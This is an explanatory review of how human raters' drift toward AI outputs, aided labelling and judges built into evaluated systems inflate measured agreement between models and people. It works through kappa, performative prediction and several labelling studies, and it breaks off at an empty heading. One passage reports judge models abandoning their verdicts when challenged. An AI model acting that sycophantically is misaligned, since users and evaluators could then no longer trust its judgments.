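# When human judgment drifts toward AI outputs: what it does to measures of agreement

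## How agreement with people is measured and why it is used

Researchers and developers often judge an AI system by how closely its answers match people's. They collect labels, ratings or answers from a group of people on a set of items, run the system on the same items, and compute an agreement metric, which measures how often or how closely the two sets of answers match. This method treats the people's answers, called the human reference data, as a standard independent of the system. But if people's judgments have shifted toward AI outputs, agreement can rise even when the system has come no closer to the judgments people would have made without that shift.

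Evaluators rely on human judgment because many tasks have no other source of correct answers. Evaluators can check directly whether a program runs or an arithmetic answer is right. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) point out in *AltRA-Test* that no comparable check exists for the quality of a chatbot's reply, so human judgment defines the correct label there.

### Where the human answers come from

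Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks through online platforms, supply labels in bulk. Experts such as physicians or lawyers rate outputs that laypeople cannot assess, and survey panels, which are standing groups of respondents, supply opinions. Chatbot users supply preferences. On the public website Chatbot Arena, visitors compare two models' answers to the same question and vote for the better one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes how the site's leaderboard turns these votes into a win rate, the share of comparisons in which people prefer one model's answer to another's.

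Published studies usually have few raters. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) manually reviewed 284 papers on text generation from the main computational-linguistics conferences of 2024 and 2025. Among the papers that described their raters, 50% used domain experts, 31% used students and 13% used the papers' own authors. The median number of raters was three. Only about half of the papers with more than one rater reported how well the raters agreed.

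Developers use such data for both training and testing. To train a language model on human preferences, a developer has people choose the answer they prefer from each pair, fits a second model to predict their choices, and then adjusts the language model toward answers that the second model scores highly. To test a finished model, an evaluator compares its output directly with the human labels or asks people to rate it.

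As human rating has grown more expensive, researchers have also made more use of agreement to check judge models, which are language models that rate other models' outputs in place of people. Several people rate each item in a test set, and the evaluator merges their ratings into a single "gold label", often by majority vote, then counts how often the judge matches it. A judge that matches often enough then rates thousands of outputs that no person reads. Mei and colleagues found that the share of papers at EMNLP, a large annual conference, that used both people and judge models to rate the same qualities rose from 4% in 2023 to 30% in 2024, then fell to 12% in 2025. Some researchers skip this check, at least at first. In *Enjoy Your Talk*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) present a "human-centered" conversation benchmark in which a judge model scores empathy and similar qualities. They had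 scheduled a study with human raters but had not yet reported it.

### Counting agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two sides give the same label. It is easy to read, but two raters who both say "acceptable" most of the time will often coincide by luck. Cohen's kappa removes that part. With *p*ₒ for the raw agreement and *p*ₑ for the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each side uses each label,

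κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

A kappa of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, but it is calculated from disagreement, as 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters and with missing labels, and it can count small disagreements on a rating scale as less serious than large ones. The F1 score treats the human label as correct and is calculated for one category at a time. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of the items the model put in the category that people also put there, and recall is the share of the items people put there that the model found.

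Suppose a model and a human rater both label two batches of 100 answers as acceptable or unacceptable. In the first batch, each says "acceptable" 70% of the time, and they agree on 80 answers. They would agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 of the answers by chance, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. In the second batch, each says "acceptable" 90% of the time, and they agree on 90 answers. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa falls to 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44.

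| | First batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "acceptable" | 60 | 85 |
| Both say "unacceptable" | 20 | 5 |
| They disagree | 20 | 10 |
| Raw agreement | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Chance agreement | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| F1 for "acceptable" | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| F1 for "unacceptable" | 0.67 | 0.50 |

Raw agreement rose by ten points, but kappa fell because the two sides agreed on a smaller share of the answers that drew objections. In the first batch, at least one side objected to 40 answers, and both objected to half of those. In the second, at least one side objected to 15, and both objected to a third of those. If the job is to catch bad answers, the second result is worse. A rise in raw agreement over time may therefore mean only that both sides have become more lenient, and a reader needs the frequency of each label to rule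 that out.

The same thing happens with real data. When Mei and colleagues tested their own coders on five papers, the coders matched the lead authors' answers on 81% of yes/no questions and on 69% of multiple-choice questions. The kappas were 0.51 and 0.52. (A sample methods statement later in the same paper gives 73% and 0.54 for the yes/no questions, so the exact values are best taken loosely.)

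### People's agreement with one another as a yardstick

These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how often people agree with each other on the same task. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, assembled ten datasets with several human annotators each, and agreement varied widely between them. Two annotators judging the sentiment of restaurant reviews agreed 86% of the time. Experts choosing the better of two chatbot conversations in the MT-Bench dataset agreed 66% of the time. Crowdworkers choosing among 16 categories for the relation between two associated words agreed 33% of the time. A model that matches people on 70% of items would be doing badly on the reviews but rather well on the conversations.

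Researchers often call human agreement a ceiling for models, because if people match each other on two thirds of items, a model shouldn't be expected to match them on all. The term is a little too strong. A majority vote cancels some individual raters' mistakes, so a model can match the majority more often than a typical rater does.

People can also disagree for reasons other than error. Guerdan and colleagues distinguish lapses of attention, real differences in how people read the task, and an effect of the rating form itself. A rater who finds "toxic" and "not toxic" equally defensible must still tick one box, so two raters with the same view may tick different ones. A single gold label per item can hide cases where no single answer is correct. In their experiment with five commercial models rating the toxicity of online comments, the usual validation method selected a judge that performed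 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for such cases.

### Deciding whether a model may replace a rater

Calderon and colleagues' alternative annotator test uses a model's agreement with human annotators to decide whether the model can replace them. It needs at least three human annotators and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items.

The researcher sets one annotator aside and compares both that person and the model with the remaining annotators. Suppose Ann, Ben and the model label an answer acceptable, and Carla labels it unacceptable. When Carla is set aside, the model matches both remaining annotators and she matches neither, so the model wins the item. When Ann is set aside, she and the model each match one of the remaining two, and a tie counts in favor of both. For each annotator, the researcher then calculates the proportion of all items on which the model did at least as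 well as the person and the proportion on which the person did at least as well as the model.

A statistical test then checks whether the model's proportion exceeds the person's proportion minus an allowance, ε, which is included because people cost more. The recommended allowance is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. The researcher repeats the test for every annotator, corrects for running several tests at once, and computes the winning rate, which is the share of annotators against whom the model passed the test. If the winning rate is 0.5 or more, the model may replace a human annotator.

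A model's result on the test can differ sharply from what its accuracy suggests. GPT-4o matched the majority label on 68% of the MT-Bench comparisons but failed, with a winning rate of zero. On the word relations it matched only 38% but passed, because the crowdworkers agreed so little with each other. The result also depends heavily on the allowance, ε. Almost every model passed on almost every dataset when ε was above 0.3, and almost all failed when it was below 0.05. A model that passes is therefore good enough for its price, but may still be somewhat worse than the person it replaces.

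Lopsided labels are a problem here, as they are for raw agreement. In SummEval, a collection of rated summaries, people gave the top score for consistency 89% of the time. Mistral-v3, a small model, was the only one with a similar spread of scores, and it also gave the top score very often. It did far better on consistency than stronger models that gave the top score about 30% of the time. Calderon and colleagues suggest reweighting the items to correct for this.

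Their procedure requires the same annotators to label every item, which is rare in crowdsourced data. Omar and colleagues' version drops that requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, swaps one for the model's label, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. By default, the swap may increase disagreement by at most a tenth. If the human panel has an alpha of 0.60, its disagreement is 0.40, so alpha may fall by 0.04. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, models passed in 71 of 201 pairings under the default prompt. In 49 of those, the mixed panel agreed more than the all-human one.

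One of the datasets, a set of small photographs, has independent correct answers, so it can be used to check whether the models that pass the test are accurate. Of nine model set-ups at least as accurate as the average person, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test works when human errors are scattered, but Omar and colleagues state that it cannot detect errors the model shares with the annotators.

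### From agreement to alignment

In research practice, "human alignment" often means one of these numbers. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, built a system that keeps a judge model in line with human ratings by rewriting the judge's instructions as feedback comes in. They define human alignment as agreement with human judgments on the task at hand, and distinguish it from the wider question of whether a model behaves safely. They use 600 German and English customer-service conversations from online shopping, rated for bias, toxicity and personalization. For each turn, they average three human ratings on a scale from 1 to 5 and measure how far the judge's score is from that average. In the initial screening, the best set-up with a GPT judge was off by about 0.48 points.

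The definition does not overstate what is measured, and it may be enough for maintaining a judge. But the error would also shrink if the human ratings moved toward the judge's. That could not happen in this experiment, because the ratings were recorded before it began. It could happen with feedback from live users, who read chatbot output every day.

An evaluator who concludes from high agreement that a model judges as people do, and as it should, is assuming that the labels are independent of the model, that the standard is stable, and that these particular labelers' judgment is the right standard.

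Agreement between annotators is useful evidence mainly when they are independent. Omar and colleagues argue that when independent annotators agree above chance, their labels must contain a shared signal about the items. Two annotators who had both copied the same model would also agree above chance, but their shared signal would come from the model. Raters may have seen a model's suggestion, worked with a chatbot's help or picked up its habits earlier, and the finished labels may not show it. Human labels can also influence models. Calderon and colleagues warn that some models may have been trained on public datasets such as MT-Bench and SummEval.

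Stable human judgments matter when comparing scores from different years. If a new group of raters is more forgiving than the last, or if the same raters have changed their minds, a model's score can change even though the model has not. One possible cause is drift, a change over time in the judgments that a group of people make without a model's help. Poor records make this hard to notice. Mei and colleagues found instructions to raters in only about half of the papers they reviewed, and without those instructions a later team cannot repeat the measurement in the same way.

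Even independent and stable labels depend on who gave them. Omar and colleagues tested models on DICES-350, a dataset in which people of different ages, education, genders and ethnic backgrounds rated the safety of chatbot conversations. Four models passed when the test used all raters together. Only one of them passed when the researchers required a pass in each of 13 demographic groups, and the other three failed among the Latinx raters.

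## What makes a measure of agreement circular

Agreement between a model and people is circular if it is high partly because the model helped produce the human answers it is compared with. Most of the agreement can still be genuine, even when a recent rise comes mainly from raters whose judgments have moved toward the model's outputs.

The argument that drift in human judgment inflates agreement has five premises:

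1. Many people see models' judgments on the matters that an evaluator measures.
2. Seeing them moves people's own later judgments toward the model's.
3. The shift lasts, and it goes the same way across people.
4. Evaluators take their human reference data from these people.
5. The shift is not simply people learning what is true or better.

If all five hold, rising agreement overstates the model's progress. The argument doesn't establish by how much, and a small shift among a few raters would hardly affect a score.

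Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue more broadly in *Constructive Alignment* that if developers define alignment only as satisfying the preferences people express, they cannot tell a system that respects people's agency from one that has shaped what people want.

### What would make each premise false

Exposure counts only if it is to model judgments on the task in question. Someone who debugs code with a chatbot every day may never have seen one rate the toxicity of a comment. Premise 1 is false for a task if few of its raters have come across model judgments on it, directly or through other people.

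Premise 2 is false if people ignore what they see or react against it. Some evidence suggests that their judgments do change. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025), a paper on refining model behavior with growing test sets, describes earlier work on "criteria drift", in which users' standards change as they work with model outputs. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that people's preferences in conversations with language models differed from those they had stated in a survey beforehand. Neither result shows movement toward the model, since reading many chatbot answers may instead make people less patient with their stock phrases.

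The raters and the wider public may also move in opposite directions. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) prove limits on how well a model tested on a sample will do in the population when its predictions affect both. In their worst case, the sample fulfills the predictions and the population negates them. This is a mathematical possibility, not an observation about raters. But if an evaluator recruits raters from a chatbot's keenest users, those raters could come to agree with it more while everyone else agrees with it less, and the evaluator would see only the increase.

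Premise 3 is false if the effect fades before anyone collects labels, or if people move in different directions and the shifts cancel out in an average. A common direction is plausible, provided that people follow the models at all, because models resemble each other more than people do. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared models and people on situations with two possible actions. Where people split about evenly, repeated answers from a single model agreed with one another more than 91% of the time on average, and answers from ten different models agreed more than 83% of the time. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) had eight models judge whether arguments would change a mind. The models agreed with one another considerably more than with people, and their kappas against the human labels were only 0.08 to 0.18.

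Premise 4 is false if the evaluator uses labels that people gave before the models existed, or finds raters whom models have not influenced. Using a larger panel is not a substitute for either, because, as the 2025 paper on empirical alignment points out, the bias from a sample that differs systematically from the population of interest does not shrink as the sample grows.

Premise 5 is false if people's judgments have moved because they learned something. Suppose a model points out a dangerous drug interaction, and physicians then start marking down answers that overlook it. Their new labels are better than their old ones, and a model that agrees with the new labels deserves the credit. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that anchoring people to their current values may prevent the experiences through which values often change. Kanwal and Tran add that schools and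 public-health bodies shape preferences deliberately, and that many people regard this as part of their job. Distinguishing learning from mere influence requires separate criteria, such as whether people have become more accurate on questions with known answers.

Kanwal and Tran's review of the psychology also supports an objection to the whole argument. People often construct a preference while answering a question about it. They favor a medical treatment when told its survival rate and turn against it when told the equivalent death rate. If so, there may be no untouched judgment for a model to distort. But the argument needs only a comparison with how similar people would answer the same question, in the same form, without the exposure. That baseline does not have to be truer than the answers people give now. The reason a departure from it matters has to come from premise 5.

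### Three routes from a model to the labels

The most direct way for agreement to become circular is through aided labels, which a person gives while seeing a model's suggestion or with a model's help. The suggestion can pull the person's answer on that item toward it, an effect known as anchoring. Agreement can then become circular within a single session, without any lasting change in the rater or the slower process described in premises 2 and 3.

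Carry-over is a change in a person's unaided judgment of new items after exposure to a model. A rater who has spent months reading chatbot prose may come to think that a good answer has headings and a balanced conclusion. When she later rates answers without seeing any suggestions, she applies that standard. An evaluator who checks only whether the labeling tool displayed a suggestion will record her labels as independent.

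Model output can also reach people indirectly. A teacher might write a grading guide with a chatbot's help, and colleagues who have never used a chatbot might adopt the guide. Readers might pick up an argument that a columnist took from a model. Asking raters whether they use AI will not detect this, because they can truthfully answer "no" and still apply a standard that came from a model.

The routes need different remedies. Hiding the AI's suggestion prevents raters from anchoring on it when they judge an item, but it doesn't change the views they already hold when they start the task.

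### Related problems with different causes

Circular agreement resembles several better-known problems in AI evaluation. The main difference lies in what moves.

Test questions can leak into a model's training data, which raises agreement by moving the model's outputs toward the labels. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) also counts paraphrases, translations and discussions of the questions as leaks. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) acknowledges that a public set of human translation ratings may have been in its models' training data and may have inflated their agreement with people. Its other test set had never been public, which rules out that kind of leak. But using an unpublished test set does not prevent circular agreement, because the raters who labeled it may have moved toward the model's outputs.

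Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with its user. Here too, the model's judgments shift toward a person's, which can lower its agreement with other people. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) challenged judge models after they had given a verdict. When the challenger appealed to authority, the judges' agreement with human preferences fell from 67% to 48%. In a counterbalanced version of the test, agreement fell by only about three points.

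Model collapse is the loss of quality and variety that can result when developers train models on other models' output. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) mathematically analyzes this kind of training for two models that influence each other, with people selecting among the outputs. Model collapse damages the training data and the models, and could occur even if no person's judgment changed, whereas circular agreement involves a change in people's judgments.

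Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, a developer might tune a model to please raters without making it better. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, point out that a prediction can change its surroundings without anyone gaming a measure. Drivers who follow a navigation app onto the fastest road may clog it, though none of them is trying to mislead the app. Similarly, agreement can become circular even when no developer is aiming at it and no rater knows it is happening.

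### Predictions that change what they predict

Social scientists have worried about this kind of feedback for a century. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the field, begins with the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast alters the economy it describes and so invalidates itself. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that it is possible to publish a forecast that still comes true.

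Let *R*(*ŷ*) be the outcome that follows when a forecaster publishes the prediction *ŷ*, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. If *R* is continuous, its graph runs from the left edge of a square to the right edge without a break, so it must meet the diagonal at some point, where *R*(*ŷ*) = *ŷ* and the published prediction comes true. But that outcome may differ from what would have happened if the forecaster had published nothing.

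Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought the idea into machine learning. Standard theory assumes that a model faces a fixed distribution of data, *D*. They replace it with *D*(θ), the distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. The model's performative risk is its average loss, or penalty for error, on the data that its own deployment brings about:

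PR(θ) = E[ℓ(*z*; θ)], with *z* drawn from *D*(θ).

Here *z* is a data point, such as an item with its label, and ℓ is the loss. Two models now differ both in their predictions and in the data used to test them.

In a narrower case, called outcome performativity, the model's predictions can change the labels but not the items. The label on an item depends on both the item and what the model predicted for it. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) and *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) both study this case. Outcome performativity describes aided labels well, because raters get the same 500 chatbot answers whichever model is in use, and only the ratings differ.

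Outcome performativity describes carry-over less well. As Kehrenberg and colleagues define it, the only model output that can affect an item's label is the output for that item. Carry-over breaks this condition, because outputs that a rater saw last year affect how she labels an item for which she has seen no output. A "stateful" version of the theory fits better, because it lets the current distribution depend on the previous one as well as on the current model. In one simple form, a fixed share of the population stays as it was at each step and the rest respond to the model. If 10% respond at each step and the model stays the same, about 65% of the original distribution has been replaced after ten steps. If developers also retrain the model on the new labels, the labels and the model's outputs can converge on a shared error, depending on how strongly each influences the other.

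### Why low loss on *D*(θ) is weak evidence

A model can do well on *D*(θ) even if it was wrong about the world before its deployment. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives a medical example in which a model predicts that a patient will probably die, the doctors withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. The prediction then counts as correct in the hospital's records, even if the patient would have survived with treatment.

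Perdomo and colleagues show the same thing with a biased coin, and their formula applies equally to labels. In an invented example, raters who have seen no model accept 70% of polite replies and 30% of rude ones. Raters then see a model's probability that a reply is acceptable. Their acceptance rate rises if that probability is above 50% and falls if it is below, by a quarter of the difference.

For the polite replies, the model starts at the correct figure, 70%. This is 20 points above 50%, so raters shift by five points and accept 75%. The developer retrains the model to output 75%, and raters move to 76.25%. The process settles at about 76.7%, where the model's figure matches the raters' acceptance rate. The rude replies move down symmetrically and settle at 23.3%.

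| Model's figure for polite replies | Labels used for scoring | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | Before any exposure | 0.210 |
| 76.7% | After exposure to this model | 0.179 |
| 76.7% | Before any exposure | 0.214 |

The retrained model appears to have improved, with its error falling from 0.210 to 0.179. Measured against the original judgments, it is slightly worse than the model it replaced. Its error fell because the raters' answers became more one-sided and so easier to predict. A developer could reduce the error further, to 0.170, with a model that outputs 90%. Raters would then accept only 80%, so the model would be wrong even about their judgments after deployment, but their labels would be more predictable than before.

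Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate the two sources of success. If φ is the model in use until now and θ its replacement, then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, *D*(φ)) + [Risk(θ, *D*(θ)) − Risk(θ, *D*(φ))],

where Risk(θ, *D*) is the average loss of model θ on distribution *D*. The first term is low if the new model fits the data as they already are, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning. The bracket is negative if deploying the new model makes the data easier for it to predict. They call that steering, though it can happen without anyone intending it.

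Data gathered after deployment show only the sum. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data that its deployment produced, as with the 76.7% model above. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the new data contain no evidence against the model.

Even very thorough tests on the new data do not help. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) constructs a case in which an event's probability always lands within one percentage point of the forecast. A forecaster who keeps announcing a probability of about 50% is then well calibrated, meaning that the event occurs about as often as forecast. The forecasts pass every such test to within any chosen margin. Yet they explain none of the variation in outcomes, and their squared error of about 0.25 is essentially the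 worst possible. A forecast of 0% would have had an error of 0.01. The example is artificial, but it shows that agreement scores cannot be defended in general by pointing out that the model's predictions keep coming true.

### Splitting a rise in agreement

In principle, the remedy is to score old and new models on both old and new labels. In the invented example below, an evaluator has kept a frozen copy of an old model and a set of items that people labeled when that model was current. Several years later, comparable raters label the same items again under the same instructions. The percentages show raw agreement between models and labels.

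| | Old labels | New labels | Difference due to labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 70% | 79% | 9 points |
| New model | 74% | 82% | 8 points |
| Difference due to model | 4 points | 3 points | |

An evaluator who compared each model only with the labels from its own time would report agreement rising from 70% to 82%. Much of this rise would have happened without any new model, because the frozen model's agreement rose by nine points while its outputs stayed the same.

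How much of the 12-point rise belongs to the model depends slightly on the order of the changes. Replacing the model first adds four points, and replacing the labels then adds eight. Replacing the labels first adds nine points, and the model then adds three. Neither order is more correct, so the evaluator can average them:

- from the model: (4 + 3) / 2 = 3.5 points
- from the labels: (9 + 8) / 2 = 8.5 points

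The two parts add up to the full 12 points. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's formula uses only one of these orders, changing the model first, and would attribute four points to learning and eight to steering. It would also assume that the new model caused the change in the labels, which the table does not show.

With 400 items, each percentage has a standard error of about two points, so sampling error could account for a good part of the model's 3.5 points. Using the table on real systems also requires archived models and well-kept records.

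The table cannot show why the labels moved. People may have learned from the old model that some of their earlier judgments were mistaken, or they may have picked up its habits without learning anything. Or something else, such as a new professional guideline, may have moved them toward answers the model already gave. Fybish and Susnjak distinguish shifts that a deployed model causes from shifts with outside causes, and both kinds would produce the same four percentages. Human standards can shift even when the material stays the same. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), the rating of the same research idea rose by 0.44 points between two rounds, but that rise alone does not identify a cause.

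Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that if everyone has seen a single model that always gives the same output for the same item, the output's effect on the label cannot in general be separated from the item's own effect, however much of this data is collected. Raters may accept a reply because the model approved it, or because they and the model respond to the same good qualities in it. Random variation in the outputs people see can separate the two effects, as long as someone records which output each person saw. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) also uses interventions to detect outcome performativity.

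### When the judge is part of the system

Circularity can also enter through the systems that a judge model scores. *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* (Dietz, 2026) makes this argument about search engines and systems that find documents and write an answer from them. Researchers validate a judge model against people on one set of systems, then use it on later ones, assuming the agreement will hold.

Dietz argues that this assumption is failing because developers now build judge models into the systems being evaluated. A system may use a judge to reorder its search results or filter its training data. If the evaluator uses the same judge or a similar one, the score partly measures how well the system has been fitted to the judge. Validation requires the judge and the system to be independent, and they no longer are. The earlier comparison with human judgments supports using the judge only on systems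 like those tested, which did not contain judge models.

Document search offers an extreme analogy. BM25 is a standard formula for ranking documents by the words they share with a query. If an evaluator defined the relevant documents as BM25's top 20 results, BM25 would get a perfect score whether or not those documents were useful to anyone.

Dietz allows that some of the systems' gains may be real. When researchers used a judge model to reorder the results of several systems from a 2024 evaluation campaign, human assessors also found the new rankings better. Because such gains can be real, developers have a good reason to build judges into their systems, but each time they do, a judge's past agreement with people becomes a poorer guide to its reliability. Using several judges or varying their instructions offers little protection, because developers can build the same methods into their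 systems.

The argument is persuasive about the loss of independence but does not estimate how much scores are inflated. The amount will depend on how closely the judge inside a system resembles the judge that scores it.

Dietz proposes collecting fresh human judgments on current systems in every evaluation cycle, arguing that developers cannot build human judgment into a system as a reusable component. This removes the circularity between judge and system only if people's judgments have not drifted toward the models' outputs in the meantime. If they have, each new round of labels brings some of the models' influence back into the standard. Labels from before the models' release avoid that influence, but they cover only the systems that existed at the time.

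## Labels given with the model's suggestion in view

Labeling by hand is slow, so many teams have a model propose labels for people to accept or correct. Researchers call this pre-annotation. These aided labels can then enter a dataset as human labels, and a developer may later score the same model on them.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much a model's score changes when people label with its suggestions in view. They used 200 quotes from small-group conversations held in New York in 2022 about community resources and vaccine decisions during COVID-19. Community workers had written a codebook (a list of label definitions) with 20 labels for what speakers talked about, such as the influence of family and friends. Several labels could apply to one quote. Another 200 quotes came from conversations in Boston before the 2021 mayoral election,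 with a codebook of 41 labels.

Five crowdworkers labeled each quote, and each worker took part in only one version of the task. Workers in the control group saw no suggestions. For the others, GPT-4 had chosen labels in advance, and the researchers presented them in three ways:

- as a list of "suggested tags" after the quote
- as the same list, with a note that the tags came from AI
- as highlighted options in the labeling form

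They also repeated the plain list with suggestions from another model, Llama 3.1 70B, and with the Boston quotes. A label counted as the human label if at least three of the five workers chose it. The results that follow come from the preprint of Schroeder and colleagues' paper, which reports 410 annotators, while the conference version reports 350.

Without suggestions, the majority chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested for the New York quotes. With suggestions, it chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on the presentation. Although neither model had changed, GPT-4's average F1 score rose from 0.47 on the unaided labels to 0.79 on labels made with its own suggestions, and Llama's rose from 0.44 to 0.79 on labels made with Llama's suggestions.

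The workers do not seem to have been careless. They spent 66 to 79 seconds per quote with GPT-4's suggestions, compared with 54 seconds without them, though some of the extra time may have gone into answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were. They failed the comprehension checks about as often as the control group and reported more confidence in their answers. An evaluator who screened for rushed or inattentive workers would probably have kept these labels.

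### One label worked through

The label "basing decisions on data" applies when a speaker cites evidence as a reason for a vaccine decision. Unaided majorities gave it to 4 quotes, and majorities who saw GPT-4's list gave it to 19. GPT-4's F1 score for the label rose from 0.36 to 0.81. Those scores fit the following counts, in which the second and third rows are inferred from the F1 scores:

| | Unaided labels | Aided labels |
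|---|---|---|
| Quotes that people gave the label | 4 | 19 |
| Quotes that GPT-4 gave the label | 18 | 18 |
| Quotes that both gave the label | 4 | 15 |
| Precision | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| F1 | 0.36 | 0.81 |

GPT-4 found all four quotes that the unaided labels marked, but the other 14 of its 18 suggestions were wrong by those labels. Only three of the 18 were wrong by the aided labels. The change would also mislead anyone studying the speakers. Data was the rarest of three personal motives for vaccination in the unaided labels, far behind the wish to get back to normal, but the two were tied in the aided labels.

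The effect varied widely between labels. GPT-4's score for "discussion of post-pandemic future" was 0.81 whether people labeled with or without suggestions, while its score for "trust, rapport, and relationships" rose from 0.28 without them to 0.82 with them. Suggestions could change the result most where the model and unaided people had interpreted the codebook differently.

The participants were crowdworkers doing a deliberately ambiguous task, so the numbers should not be applied to other settings. Some of the control group may also have consulted a chatbot without saying so, as crowdworkers sometimes do, which would make the measured effect too small.

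Taking suggestions from one model and scoring another would probably reduce the problem but not remove it. When Schroeder and colleagues treated GPT-4's labels as correct and scored Llama on them, Llama's F1 was 0.62, higher than either model's score against unaided people. The two models evidently applied parts of the codebook alike, in ways that people did not. Labels made with Llama's help would therefore probably favor GPT-4 too, though less strongly. For the same reason, a second model would be a poor check on the aided labels.

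### Why annotators agree more with one another

Agreement among annotators, the usual check on label quality, fails for aided labels, because a shared suggestion also pulls the annotators toward each other.

Suppose two annotators cannot interpret a set of quotes, so each chooses every yes/no label by flipping a coin. Their kappa is 0. Now both see the same suggestions, which also come from coin flips. Each annotator adopts the suggestion 60% of the time and flips a coin the rest of the time, so each matches the suggestions on 80% of the quotes. The two annotators then match each other on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the quotes. Chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is now 0.18 / 0.50 = 0.36, although the labels still contain no information about the quotes.

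In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, the share of GPT-4's suggested labels that all five workers chose rose from 8% in the control group to 38% when the form highlighted those labels. These suggestions carried information, so some of the added agreement may reflect better labels, but we cannot tell how much from agreement alone.

A study with correct answers can measure accuracy separately from agreement. In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 17 clinical research staff read 20 medical notes and recorded side effects of cancer immunotherapy, with and without an AI system's draft. With the draft, agreement on the severity of current side effects, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.22–0.51 to 0.82–0.85. Accuracy changed much less. The odds of a completely correct annotation rose by a factor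 of 1.45, and the lower bound of the confidence interval was 1.01. On severity grades for past and current side effects together, 8 of 16 participants became more accurate with the draft, 6 became less accurate and 2 stayed the same. If people agree far more but are not clearly more accurate, many of their remaining errors must be shared.

Agreement can rise just as sharply among specialists. In *Retinal lesion annotation on fundus imaging* (Lepetit-Aimon, Playout and colleagues, 2026), three senior retina specialists outlined signs of diabetic eye disease on photographs. The overlap between each pair of specialists, measured as the area both marked divided by the area at least one marked, averaged only 0.16. When specialists corrected an AI draft, the average was 0.71, and they kept over 90% of the draft's lesions. The comparison is rough, because the aided round used only 16 of the 51 images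 and two of its three annotators were new and more junior. *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* also found that physicians' outlines agreed better when they started from an AI draft. It warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output.

The majority vote also cannot correct an error that all five people took from the same list. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which errors were more systematic in pre-annotated data than in data labeled by people alone.

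### Who lets wrong suggestions through

Beck and colleagues ran a randomized experiment on a task with correct answers. Each of the 2,784 participants saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse-gas emissions figure "according to the AI". They checked each figure against its table and marked it as correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the figures themselves so that they could control the errors.

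The researchers varied three features of the task, in all eight combinations. Some participants had to enter the right value whenever they rejected one, while others only had to reject it. The first three values were either all correct or all wrong. Half of the participants could earn a £0.75 bonus by finishing in the most accurate tenth. The researchers then measured performance on the remaining seven tables, four of which had wrong values.

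Participants who had to enter a replacement rejected fewer values. They accepted more wrong values, as the researchers had predicted, but also more correct ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, and there was no difference in accuracy in a statistical model that controlled for personal characteristics. The extra work therefore didn't reduce overall accuracy, but it is still a problem for an evaluator because accepting more suggestions raises agreement with whichever model supplied them.

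Neither the bonus nor the quality of the first three values had a clear effect, but attitudes toward AI did. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about AI and automation. Those more favorable toward AI accepted more wrong values and were less accurate. Skeptics caught more errors, though they also rejected more correct values. Participants who had skipped the survey, whom Beck and colleagues regard as typical of the US crowdworkers a project would ordinarily recruit, performed much like the favorable ones. Attitudes cannot be assigned at random, so something else about these people may explain part of the difference.

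Whether participants caught an error depended even more on its kind. They caught 82% of misspelled values and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors of interpretation, where the value was wrong under the definitions in the instructions. The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it cannot show how many of the missed errors people would have made on their own.

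### Expert annotators

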